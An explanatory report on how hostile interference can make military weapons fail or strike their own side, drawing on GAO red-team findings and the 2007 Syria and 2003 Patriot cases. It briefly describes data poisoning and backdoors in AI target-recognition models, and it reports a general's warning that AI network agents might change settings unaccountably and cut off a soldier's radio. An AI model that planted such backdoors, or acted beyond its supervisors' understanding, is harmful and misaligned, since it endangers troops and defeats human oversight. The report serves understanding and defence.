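# Hacked Military Weapons and the Risk That They Are Turned Against Their Own Side

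## How weapons are controlled and how an attacker can interfere

Most modern weapons depend on software and external signals. A guided missile may steer by satellite navigation, an armed drone receives its commands by radio, and an air defence crew relies on a computer to help tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones. An enemy who interferes with the signals or alters the software can change what the weapon does. The question is whether an enemy could take over a weapon this way, and whether the weapon would then stop or shoot at its owners.

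Stopping a weapon and redirecting it require very different things of an attacker. The reasons involve the whole weapon system, which includes the weapon and the sensors, software, links and people needed to use it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes in full NATO's agreed definition, which likewise includes personnel and services alongside the weapon. An attacker can therefore target a weapon system without touching the weapon itself.

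### One drone, from order to strike

Armed drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which the United States flies, carry cameras and guided missiles. Their crews sit in ground stations, sometimes on another continent.

The strike begins in command and control software, which commands use to see the battlefield and give orders to units and weapons. Staff officers pick a target, and the coordinates go to the crew. Some militaries now use AI tools to recommend targets at this stage. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that such tools are not weapon systems, since people still decide whether to pass a target on. The distinction matters less to an attacker, who could break into the network and delete a friendly unit from the shared map without tampering with any weapon. The crew may then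 receive an ordinary-looking order to fire on that unit. Vignard warned in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that enemies could manipulate such decision aids as well as the weapons themselves.

The crew's commands then travel over the data link, which is a radio, satellite or cable connection that also brings back the camera's pictures. An attacker with a transmitter in the right place can reach a radio receiver without a password. Jamming cuts the link by drowning the signal in noise. Sending false commands is far harder, because a well-designed military link encrypts its messages and checks that each one comes from a holder of the right key. An attacker can also get in over networks, through the ground computers at either end.

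In flight, the drone computes its position from satellite signals and from inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and turning. Satellite signals are faint by the time they arrive, so a modest transmitter can jam them. An attacker can also spoof them by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, which can make the drone compute a wrong position. Radio interference does not affect the inertial sensors, but their small errors add up, and the computed position slowly drifts from the true one.

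On a Reaper, it is mostly the crew who identify objects in the target area, by watching video. On some newer drones, an AI model trained on large numbers of labelled pictures marks vehicles or people in the image. Vignard illustrates the weakness of such models with a stop sign that an adversary has altered slightly. A self-driving car's model classifies it as a speed limit sign, and the car takes the wrong action. The alteration can be too small for a human to notice. An attacker can also tamper with the training pictures, which is known as data poisoning, to cause errors or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the image sets off. Many aircraft also carry identification friend or foe (IFF), which a weapon or its crew uses to check whether an object belongs to their own side, usually through an exchange of coded radio messages. If jamming or a fault suppresses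 the reply, a friendly aircraft looks like an unknown one.

A person then approves the strike based on what a screen shows. An attacker who controls the picture or the coordinates can trick that person into approving the wrong target.

Arming and firing are the last steps. A missile's warhead normally stays safe until mechanisms inside it detect the acceleration of a real launch, and the crew must give a separate command to launch it. An intruder who controlled the drone's flight but not the release of its missiles could crash it into things but not fire. Cheaper one-way attack drones lack this separation because they carry the explosive in their own body and strike by flying into the target. An intruder who can steer one therefore has most of what a strike requires.

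### Suppliers, captured equipment, training data and insiders

Jammers work only while the weapon is in use. Other routes open long before.

Much of the software and electronics in new weapons comes from civilian firms, and Vignard points out that militaries often have to add security to these parts afterward. Flaws in the parts may be ordinary mistakes or backdoors that someone added on purpose, and updates can introduce either kind for as long as the weapon is in service. Every copy of a weapon that runs the same code shares its flaws, so one attack can affect them all. An armed force could limit this danger by buying varied software, but it would then have to test many different systems together, and these may interact in ways that nobody planned. Flaws can also go undiscovered for years, as Vignard shows with the Heartbleed bug, which was in many of the world's computers for nearly two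 and a half years before anyone found it.

If the enemy captures a fallen drone, its engineers have time to take it apart, copy its software and study how its radio formats messages. This does not necessarily give them control of the drones still flying, since the owner can change the encryption keys, but it may reveal a flaw that all of those drones share.

An attacker can also tamper with a weapon's training data, but this is slower. The attacker must get altered pictures into a developer's collection, perhaps years before any battle, and the change must survive testing and retraining. An insider, such as a soldier, a contractor's engineer or a maintenance technician, already has access and may know procedures that an outsider would have to guess, so insiders are most useful for attacks that must defeat several safeguards at once. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*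 (2023), the directive that governs American weapons with autonomous functions, requires designers to build in both cybersecurity and protection against tampering.

### Five effects of an attack

What an attacker achieves by any of these routes falls somewhere on a scale of five effects.

| Effect | What happens | Knowledge and access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | The attacker reads video, positions or orders, and the weapon works as before | A receiver within range of an unprotected signal, or a foothold in a network |
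| Blocking | The weapon loses its link, its navigation signal or a computer it depends on | For jamming, the frequency band and enough power nearby; for computers, access to the network |
| Degrading | The weapon still works, but less accurately, more slowly or with more mistakes | An understanding of which inputs the weapon relies on, and a way to corrupt them |
| Diverting | The weapon goes somewhere its crew did not send it | A false signal that the receiver accepts, or control of the flight commands, plus knowledge of how the autopilot will respond |
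| Choosing a new target | The weapon strikes something the attacker picked | Influence over target selection, the victim's current position, and a way past human approval and the arming safeguards |

In 2009, American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to record unencrypted video from US drones. Watching is the lowest level of interference. It harms no one directly, but it can help attackers prepare a more ambitious attack.

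An attacker needs little more than a powerful enough transmitter and proximity to block a weapon's radio signals. Lundgren and Wood observe that many jamming and spoofing attacks cover an area and target a capacity, such as navigation, rather than one particular weapon. The attacker may not know which drones are overhead. A drone that loses its link may circle, fly home, land, or continue to the last coordinates it received, depending on its programming. An attacker who knows which response to expect can exploit it to divert the drone by blocking its link.

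The last step on the scale, from diverting a weapon to striking a particular person with it, is the largest. A diverted drone goes to the wrong place and may hit somebody there by chance. To strike a chosen victim, an attacker has to know where that person currently is, supply a target that the weapon's software accepts, deceive or bypass the person who approves the strike, and get the warhead to arm. If any of these fails, the likely result is a lost or crashed drone. One shortcut is to corrupt the map at headquarters, so that the owner's own crew carries out the remaining steps with valid keys and working safeguards.

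### Soft damage and hard damage

In this report, we call it soft damage when an attack makes a weapon fail, stop or get lost without striking anyone. We call it hard damage when the attack makes the weapon strike its owner's forces, allies or civilians.

The terms "soft damage" and "hard damage" describe the consequence of an attack on a weapon, while the similar military terms "soft kill" and "hard kill" describe how a defender stops an incoming weapon. In a soft kill, the defender jams the weapon or lures it away with decoys. In a hard kill, the defender physically destroys it, for instance with a gun or an interceptor missile. A soft kill can cause hard damage, for example if a defender jams an attacking drone and it falls on the troops who launched it.

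Designers have some influence over which kind of damage an attack causes. The Department of Defense requires weapons with autonomous functions to break off an engagement, or get further input from the operator, if they cannot complete it within the time and area the commander intended. Under such a rule, a confused weapon will tend to cause soft damage. But the Department also states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". If a weapon shut down at every doubtful signal, an enemy could disarm it with a cheap transmitter.

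### Remotely controlled and autonomous weapons

The Reaper is a remotely controlled weapon, which means that a person who is not on board flies it and selects what it attacks. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition comes from a Department of Defense directive, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can step in and stop it. The Department uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons such as a homing missile that steers itself to a target an operator has selected. An autopilot alone does not make a drone autonomous in this sense. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026 while an update of the directive was pending, says that people routinely confuse these categories.

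Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think it is misleading to label a weapon as either autonomous or not, and prefer to ask how autonomous it is. They also point out that weapons have had some autonomy for decades. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in defensive guns, both in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could.

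Governments have moved towards a common definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a United Nations group of government experts, provisionally described them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has set the parameters of the target beforehand. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and AFP (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed. The final wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, adds that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", but it is not legally binding. The review conference in November did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia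 opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Lundgren and Wood find a gap in definitions of this type. Read strictly, a rule about weapons that "can" select and engage targets would not cover a weapon while it is malfunctioning. They propose adding the words "if properly functioning", so that a temporary fault does not take the weapon outside the rule. Without such an addition, a hack that disabled a weapon's target selection could also exempt it from the rule.

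Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, and the weapon may operate without a data link, which leaves less for an enemy to jam. Vignard records that some people defend autonomous weapons for that reason. But without a link, the operators cannot easily tell whether the weapon is working properly or whether someone has compromised it, and the longer it stays out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find a flaw. The operators may also be unable to repair it or call it back. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 asked states to ensure that they could deactivate such weapons in time, or that the weapons could disable themselves. A remote off switch would help, but an enemy could try to forge the command that triggers it.

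### Malfunction, human error and hostile interference

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack by a force on its own or allied troops, whatever the cause. Accounts of hacked weapons often confuse three causes. In a malfunction, a part breaks or the software contains a mistake, and no enemy is involved. In human error, the equipment works as intended, but someone enters the wrong coordinates, misreads a display or fires too soon. In hostile interference, an enemy deliberately alters the signals, data or software that the weapon or its crew relies on. Only hostile interference can produce hard damage as defined above.

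The Department of Defense groups all three under "failure", together with decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. This makes sense for engineers, because the weapon should avoid hitting the wrong people whatever went wrong. But it makes the danger of hacking harder to judge, because the category doesn't separate hacking from other causes of failure.

Real cases can also have several causes. For example, an enemy might jam a radio so that a friendly aircraft's IFF reply does not get through, and a crew whose display gives no hint of jamming might then fire. Interference, poor design and human judgement would all have contributed, and an account that named only one of them would be incomplete. Vignard describes another case, in which automated systems from different suppliers, each following its own correct logic, trigger one another and cause friendly fire before a human can intervene.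 An enemy might provoke such a chain reaction on purpose, and from the outside it could look the same as an accident.

Learning systems make the diagnosis even harder, because operators who are used to surprising but useful behaviour from an AI model are less likely to recognise surprising behaviour as a sign of an attack. Vignard expects that if an autonomous weapon turned on its own side, the owner might ground the whole class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack. A single case of hard damage could thus put many more weapons out of action than the attacker had tampered with, and even a malfunction could have that effect if the owner suspected a hack. Because hitting the wrong side is not by itself evidence of hacking, investigators need positive evidence to establish hostile interference, such as altered code, a recording of the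 false signal or traces of an intruder in the network.

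## What tests of American weapons found, 2018 to 2026

After a test, unlike after a battle, investigators know who interfered with a weapon and how. The US Department of Defense regularly has testers try to break into its new weapons, but it keeps the details secret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read some of the test reports and published an unclassified account of them, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had "mission-critical" flaws, which an attacker could use to keep the weapon from doing its job.

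### How the testers got in

For the 2018 study, GAO's auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons and interviewed officials at nine programme offices, which manage the development and purchase of weapons. The auditors hand-picked the nine to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to others, so the interviews can illustrate problems but cannot be used to estimate a percentage for the whole arsenal. The statement about nearly all weapons refers to programmes that had reached operational testing, a late stage of development that helps the Department decide whether to put a weapon into service. The Pentagon's testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this stage. Its annual report for 2017 also stated that tests consistently uncovered mission-critical flaws.

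The testers worked as red teams, which look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with its owner's permission. Most had a few days to a few weeks. The Department sorts attackers into four tiers, from "nascent" ones, who know only what is public, to "advanced" ones, who can run long operations against a target they have studied in detail. The red teams mostly used tools and techniques from the lowest three tiers.

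In one test, two people took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected that such times are a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy could spend months or years breaking in. GAO kept the nine-second example only to show how easy access was. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers found online. On another system, internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

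Once inside, the teams could often move through the rest of the system. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live, disrupted the system and observed how the operators reacted. Another made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. A simple scan, a basic first step for most attackers, caused parts of some weapons to shut down. The testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after such a scan.

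One weapon did better and kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a ship.

Operators often did not notice that testers had broken into their weapons. One red team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". On one weapon, the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators mistook the reboot for a malfunction because the system often crashed anyway. In several tests, the system logs had recorded the intrusion, but the operators had not reviewed them. Knowing about an attack did not always help. One crew tried to block the testers, who easily got around the obstacle, and another needed outside help to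 restore its system.

Some of these flaws were already known. In one test, the red team found that the programme office had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and it used the same flaws to take control of the system again. The officials said they had worked out a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it out of the system. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

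Most of what the red teams did was watching, blocking or degrading on the scale of five effects. They read screens, copied files, shut systems down and showed that they could alter data. GAO's examples include no case in which testers redirected a weapon or fired it at a target they chose. GAO lists missile targeting and flying aircraft among the software-dependent functions that an attacker might affect, but it published no test result showing either. "Full control" of an unnamed system may or may not have included control over its weapons. The captured terminals come closest to the conditions for hard damage, if the crew used them to approve strikes.

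### Were the tests realistic?

Many programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test. As evidence, they listed the protections they had installed. GAO replied that protections work only if they are set up properly, and that red teams routinely defeated ones that weren't. Several officials also pointed out that their weapons usually had no direct connection to the internet. But attackers can get in by other routes, such as a weapon's radio and radar receivers, the USB devices that technicians plug into it, and any less protected computers on the same network.

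Officials whose weapons had been tested had a better argument, which was that the results were unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. In one programme the testers had asked for design details, and officials felt they were being asked to point out their own weak spots. The test organisations and the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, rejected this argument, saying that an enemy does not have a red team's deadlines or small budget, and that the extra information and access let testers imitate a more capable attacker in the time they have.

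An enemy may also be able to steal the inside knowledge that testers receive. Euronews (2018) reported in December that the Pentagon's inspector general had audited five of the 104 military facilities that manage ballistic missile defence systems and technical information. The auditors concluded that the Army, the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency had not protected the networks holding that information from unauthorised access. They did not test whether anyone could interfere with an interceptor, but this information would help an attacker try.

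The objection is still partly valid for the reports of how quickly testers broke in. Testers who took an hour to gain first access may have had a briefing, so their time is not a reliable guide to how long a foreign intelligence service would need. Such a service would also first have to get near the equipment or into a connected network. The objection does not account for the default passwords, which anyone could have looked up.

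Other limits on the tests made weapons look safer than they were. One red team had only 41 hours with a system. Another could not attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it, and a third could not enter through classified networks. The tests GAO reviewed generally left out industrial control systems, which can run a ship's engines and fire suppression, and none looked for counterfeit parts. Because time was short, the teams looked for the easiest way in rather than trying to list every flaw. GAO therefore judged that the Department knew of only a fraction of the flaws in its weapons.

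The study is limited as evidence about war. GAO did not name any weapon, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular flaw would have mattered in combat. Many of the weapons were still in development, and their engineers may have repaired the flaws before any soldier used them. A red team's job is done once it has taken over a terminal, but a wartime attacker would still have to choose the right moment to act and keep the access until then.

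Weapons already in service were not necessarily safer. Some had been fielded before the Department began serious cybersecurity testing, and in 2018 it had no permanent process for periodically checking fielded weapons. Congress had ordered it to evaluate the vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO cautioned that an untested weapon is not necessarily more or less secure than a tested one.

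### Contracts that did not ask for security

Some of these problems began long before the weapons were tested. Experts and officials told GAO that until around 2014 the Department focused on protecting its networks and ordinary computers and paid little attention to weapons. As a result, many weapons started out with no high-level cybersecurity requirement. Some programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity tests, arguing that nobody had required their weapons to be secure.

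The Department then changed its policies, and GAO's follow-up, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), looked at whether contracts reflected the changes. The auditors examined five programmes, which were developing a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the government signed them. The auditors could not fully judge the other two, because one programme's requirements were in a classified document and the other's first contract covered only part of the design.

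The contracts were much more exact about other things than about cybersecurity. One specified how much vibration the system had to withstand in transport, with separate figures for jet and propeller aircraft, and had requirements for dust, sand and fungus. Another ruled out sharp edges that could injure someone. The government later added cybersecurity requirements to three of the contracts, but in two cases these were general statements that the system should follow Department policy. Contractors told GAO that they cannot work out what to build from phrases such as "be cyber resilient".

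None of the five contracts originally explained how the government would check the weapon's cybersecurity. If a contract calls for a vehicle that can go 60 miles per hour and the vehicle only reaches 55, the contractor has failed to meet the contract. Without a comparable standard for security, the government has little basis for rejecting an insecure weapon, and it may have to pay extra for protection it didn't ask for in the contract.

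All five contracts dated from 2015 and 2016, after the Department had issued its new risk management policy but before the services had written detailed instructions for applying it, so they may make current practice look worse than it is. GAO also found progress. All five programmes had carried out or planned cybersecurity tests, and one had held four assessments within a year and changed its design as a result. But a wider GAO review in 2020 found that 14 of 42 major programmes had not completed any cybersecurity assessment. The testing office wrote in its 2019 annual report that the Department was still fielding systems without adequate cybersecurity, and that the gap between its test teams and hostile states' hackers was widening.

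Fixing the contracts has been slow. In 2021 GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to tell programme offices how to write cybersecurity into contracts, as the Air Force had already done. The Army published guidance in March 2022, which GAO now considers sufficient. In May 2026 the Navy said it expected to finish the guidance for itself and the Marines by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

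### A missile, a warning system and the B-2

The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems* (2021), since declassified in part, reached a more favourable conclusion about older weapons. It covers five systems in service: a guided missile for attacking enemy air defences, a system that warns aircraft of incoming missiles and jams them with a laser, a military radio system, the B-2 bomber and the weapons package of the AC-130J gunship. According to the audit, the officials in charge of all five had followed the Defense Department's risk management rules and had updated their security requirements as intelligence agencies reported new threats. The auditors made no recommendations and cited some of the officials' practices as examples for others, such as exercises in which staff talk through possible attacks.

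This does not contradict the red teams' results, because the auditors interviewed officials and read documents, including the results of penetration tests, but did not attack anything themselves. They selected the five systems without statistical sampling, so the result does not extend to other weapons. The rules generally require an "authorization to operate", which records that a responsible official has accepted the remaining risk. A weapon can have this authorization and still have a flaw that nobody has found.

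The released text omits the most informative details. A 2019 assessment identified a threat to the AC-130J's weapons package, but the Department removed the description of the threat. The B-2's security manager provided a memorandum about cyber testing, but the sentence about it ends before giving the memorandum's contents.

In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, security researcher Lukasz Olejnik reads more into these gaps, arguing that one can "reasonably conclude" from the audit that weapons contain serious weaknesses, including some that would let an enemy take control. GAO's test results make serious weaknesses likely. Some may also let an enemy take control, but the declassified pages do not support that claim, since they show only that officials looked for threats and took measures against them.

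Olejnik also thinks that getting access to a weapon is hard because weapons have few points of entry and use unusual technology, citing a report from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy. The missile warning system in the audit, for example, exchanges data with the aircraft that carries it but does not connect to any outside network, so an attacker would have to go through the aircraft, the maintenance crew or a supplier. Suppliers are a real concern, and Olejnik quotes the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, on incidents that "may have been unsuccessful attacks" on critical weapons through malicious parts. The board did not confirm that these were attacks.

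### Fewer people to supervise the tests

On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff and drop any functions that the law did not require or that duplicated others' work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office then lost many of its civilian posts, including those of action officers, who each follow particular weapons through their tests. The office had 173 programmes to oversee in 2025.

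The remaining action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their field, or both, and that this made the military more likely to deliver weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The officers have an interest in saying that their office is now too small, and GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But GAO agreed that the cuts limit how closely and how widely the office can supervise testing. It did not measure the effect on cybersecurity separately. Since the office oversees the trials in which red teams had found flaws in nearly every weapon, losing expertise there could leave more flaws unreported.

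The action officers also worried that the services might choose the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track meant to produce prototypes or usable weapons within five years, partly to avoid some of the usual tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reports that the Department plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive programmes on this track, and that more of the largest programmes are using it than a year earlier. Most of the programmes that GAO surveyed also reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing staff who left.

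The July assessment tracks how many programmes complete their key cybersecurity assessments before the next stage of development. It also tracks whether they have a strategy for "zero trust", a network design that checks every user and device, even those already inside. These measures can show that a programme skipped its tests, but not whether the red team broke into a weapon that was tested.

The assessment also helps explain why the past decade's reforms may be slow to show results. In 2018 GAO warned that the new requirements applied mainly to new programmes, so weapons designed under them might not reach troops for many years. GAO says major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. At that pace, a weapon that began development under the 2017 rules would not arrive before 2029.

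### AI and the "tenfold" rise in flaws

Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), relying on a Washington Post article, reported that AI had caused a "tenfold" spike in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's ageing computer networks. The figure sounds like the update these studies lack. It came from a speech that General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence organisation, gave at a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 10 September 2026.

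DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, reported the speech the same day in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). In its account, Stanton said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix, had grown "by a factor of ten", without giving a starting date or a count. The speech was about defending networks. Stanton brought up weapons mainly as a comparison, complaining that the military had looked after its tanks, aircraft and ships but for three decades had not treated its network with the same care. The figure therefore doesn't show that American weapons have ten times as many flaws as before. It may not even show that software has got worse, since AI can also raise the count by finding existing flaws.

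In March 2026, three other security experts, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, also said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). They too were talking about software in general.

AI that finds flaws in commercial software could still put weapons that contain it at risk, and weapons are slow to repair. Officials in one programme told GAO for its 2018 study that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months, because a change that would only annoy email users could be catastrophic in an aircraft or a missile. Some weapons can only receive updates when they return to particular bases. If AI finds a flaw in a commercial component within days, an enemy could have months to exploit it.

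AI also makes small flaws more useful to attackers. According to DefenseScoop, Stanton said that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but that AI can now chain together several seemingly insignificant ones to achieve a serious effect. Red teams with a few days to test a weapon had little reason to look for such chains when there was an easier way in, so a weapon could still be open to this kind of attack even after every flaw they found was fixed. An attacker would need a copy of the weapon's software or access to a running system. Both are harder to get than a commercial program, but spies and captured equipment can provide them.

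The military wants to use the same technology for defence. DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that Task Force Lexington, an Army unit, has planned a cyber protection team of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves. The Army has also asked companies for defensive agents under a programme called Project Griffin.

Stanton supports this. But in the speech that DefenseScoop covered, the general also warned that an agent might change a network setting for reasons its human supervisors do not understand, and so cut off an infantryman's radio in the middle of a fight. The effect on the soldier would be much the same as if an enemy had jammed it.

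## Air defence errors with and without a hacker: Syria in 2007 and Patriot in 2003

GAO's red teams took over operators' screens in tests. Two wartime cases help show what could happen if an enemy did the same to an air defence crew. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Syria, and magazines soon reported that Israel had first hacked Syria's air defence network. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen without any enemy interference. The Syrian case is better known, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

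### Syria, 2007

On the night of 5 September 2007, at least eight Israeli fighters flew across Syria and dropped about 17 tons of bombs on a building at Al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Israel kept silent about the raid until 2018, when it released these details, according to The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor*. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, which Syria has consistently denied. Syria's air defences did not stop the aircraft on the way in or out.

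In the usual account, the Syrian operators saw no threat on their radar screens because Israel controlled what the screens displayed. OODA Loop's *CNA and Operation Orchard* (2007), published a month after the raid, drew on reporting in the magazine *Aviation Week* about Suter, an American airborne system. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a summary by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes how Suter works. The system's sensors pick up a radar's emissions and compare them with a database to identify the radar. Its operators then beam signals into the enemy's antennas to insert false messages or phantom targets into the network. OODA Loop wrote cautiously that Israel "appears" to have used Suter or something similar and that the details were probably classified. By March 2008 the trade publication Airforce Technology was presenting the use of Suter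 as fact.

Two simpler explanations are jamming and a strike with a bomb or missile. The Aviationist's *Operation Orchard* (2014) largely credits Israel's electronic warfare aircraft with blinding the radars, and attributes the Suter story only to "some sources". In November 2007 *Aviation Week* reported that the Israelis had also struck a radar station near the Turkish border, according to the agency story *IAF strike in Syria also targeted radar station* (2007). The magazine's sources were aerospace industry officials, who said the United States had monitored electronic emissions from Syria during the raid. In CCDCOE's account, which combines the two explanations, the aircraft first attacked the station electronically, then hit it with a guided missile, and the whole Syrian radar system went down for the rest of the operation.

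The explanations differ in what the Syrian operators would have seen. Jamming usually fills a radar screen with noise, and a destroyed station stops reporting, so either would have alerted them that something was wrong. Only an attack on the network could have left them with a normal-looking picture. Radar recordings or the operators' testimony could show which explanation is right, but CCDCOE cites neither. For the electronic part of the raid, it relies on press and trade articles from 2007 to 2013.

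The raid is therefore established. The strike on the radar station is plausible but rests on the word of unnamed officials, and the hack remains conjecture. Even if the hack happened, it did only soft damage to the air defences, because Syria's missiles did not hit anything Syrian. But an attacker who could insert phantom targets might also provoke the defenders into firing, and the events of 2003 show how a crew can respond when the computer misidentifies a target.

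### How a Patriot crew mistook a Tornado for a missile

Patriot's main job in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the accident on 22 March 2003, when a Tornado bomber with a crew of two was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's IFF before take-off, and the crew had checked the switches in flight. At just under 18,000 feet, the pilot began to descend.

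A Patriot battery was tracking the aircraft. Patriot's computer classifies objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they respond to an IFF signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have.

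The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. Its equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, and a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF was also faulty. The inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission, and thought the most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying with a broken IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it was broken.

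A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen now showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly, firing early and trusting the system rather than recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They followed the rules of engagement and fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

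The crew also had little chance to check with anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked on its own, not that the weapon chose its own targets. It thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The isolation may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes.

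The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and none of them was enemy action.

### The F/A-18 and 41,000 friendly flights

On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit the F/A-18C of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, and killed him (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), in the unclassified summary of its study of Patriot's performance, says that one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Since the first was the Tornado, the second must have been White's jet. The summary does not explain why a fighter was classified as a ballistic missile, and it warns that there is often too little data to determine exact causes.

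In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Board says the aircraft's crew mistook the battery for an enemy one.

The Board found three general problems. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, American air defence systems did not share data well enough, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot ran largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust its software, which SpaceNews summarised as too much autonomy.

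Such a design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had misclassified only one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms against nine real attacks, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong most of the time.

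Errors could be expected to kill someone even if they were much rarer. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. If one in a million went wrong, there would still be a few errors.

The automation also helped Patriot crews engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage. Slowing the system down would have made friendly aircraft safer but left less time to stop a real missile. The Board nonetheless recommended giving operators more control, because it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time.

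### What an attacker would need

An attacker could cause friendly fire through a false identification, without seizing a launcher. In 2003 the Patriot launchers, missiles and firing procedures all worked, but a false identification still led to friendly fire. Human approval, which is supposed to stop an intruder, did not prevent it because the person giving approval believed the screen.

An enemy could try to create the same conditions by jamming IFF replies, cutting a battery off from its headquarters or inserting a false track into the shared picture. Blocking a signal normally causes soft damage, but it can cause hard damage if the signal identifies an aircraft as friendly.

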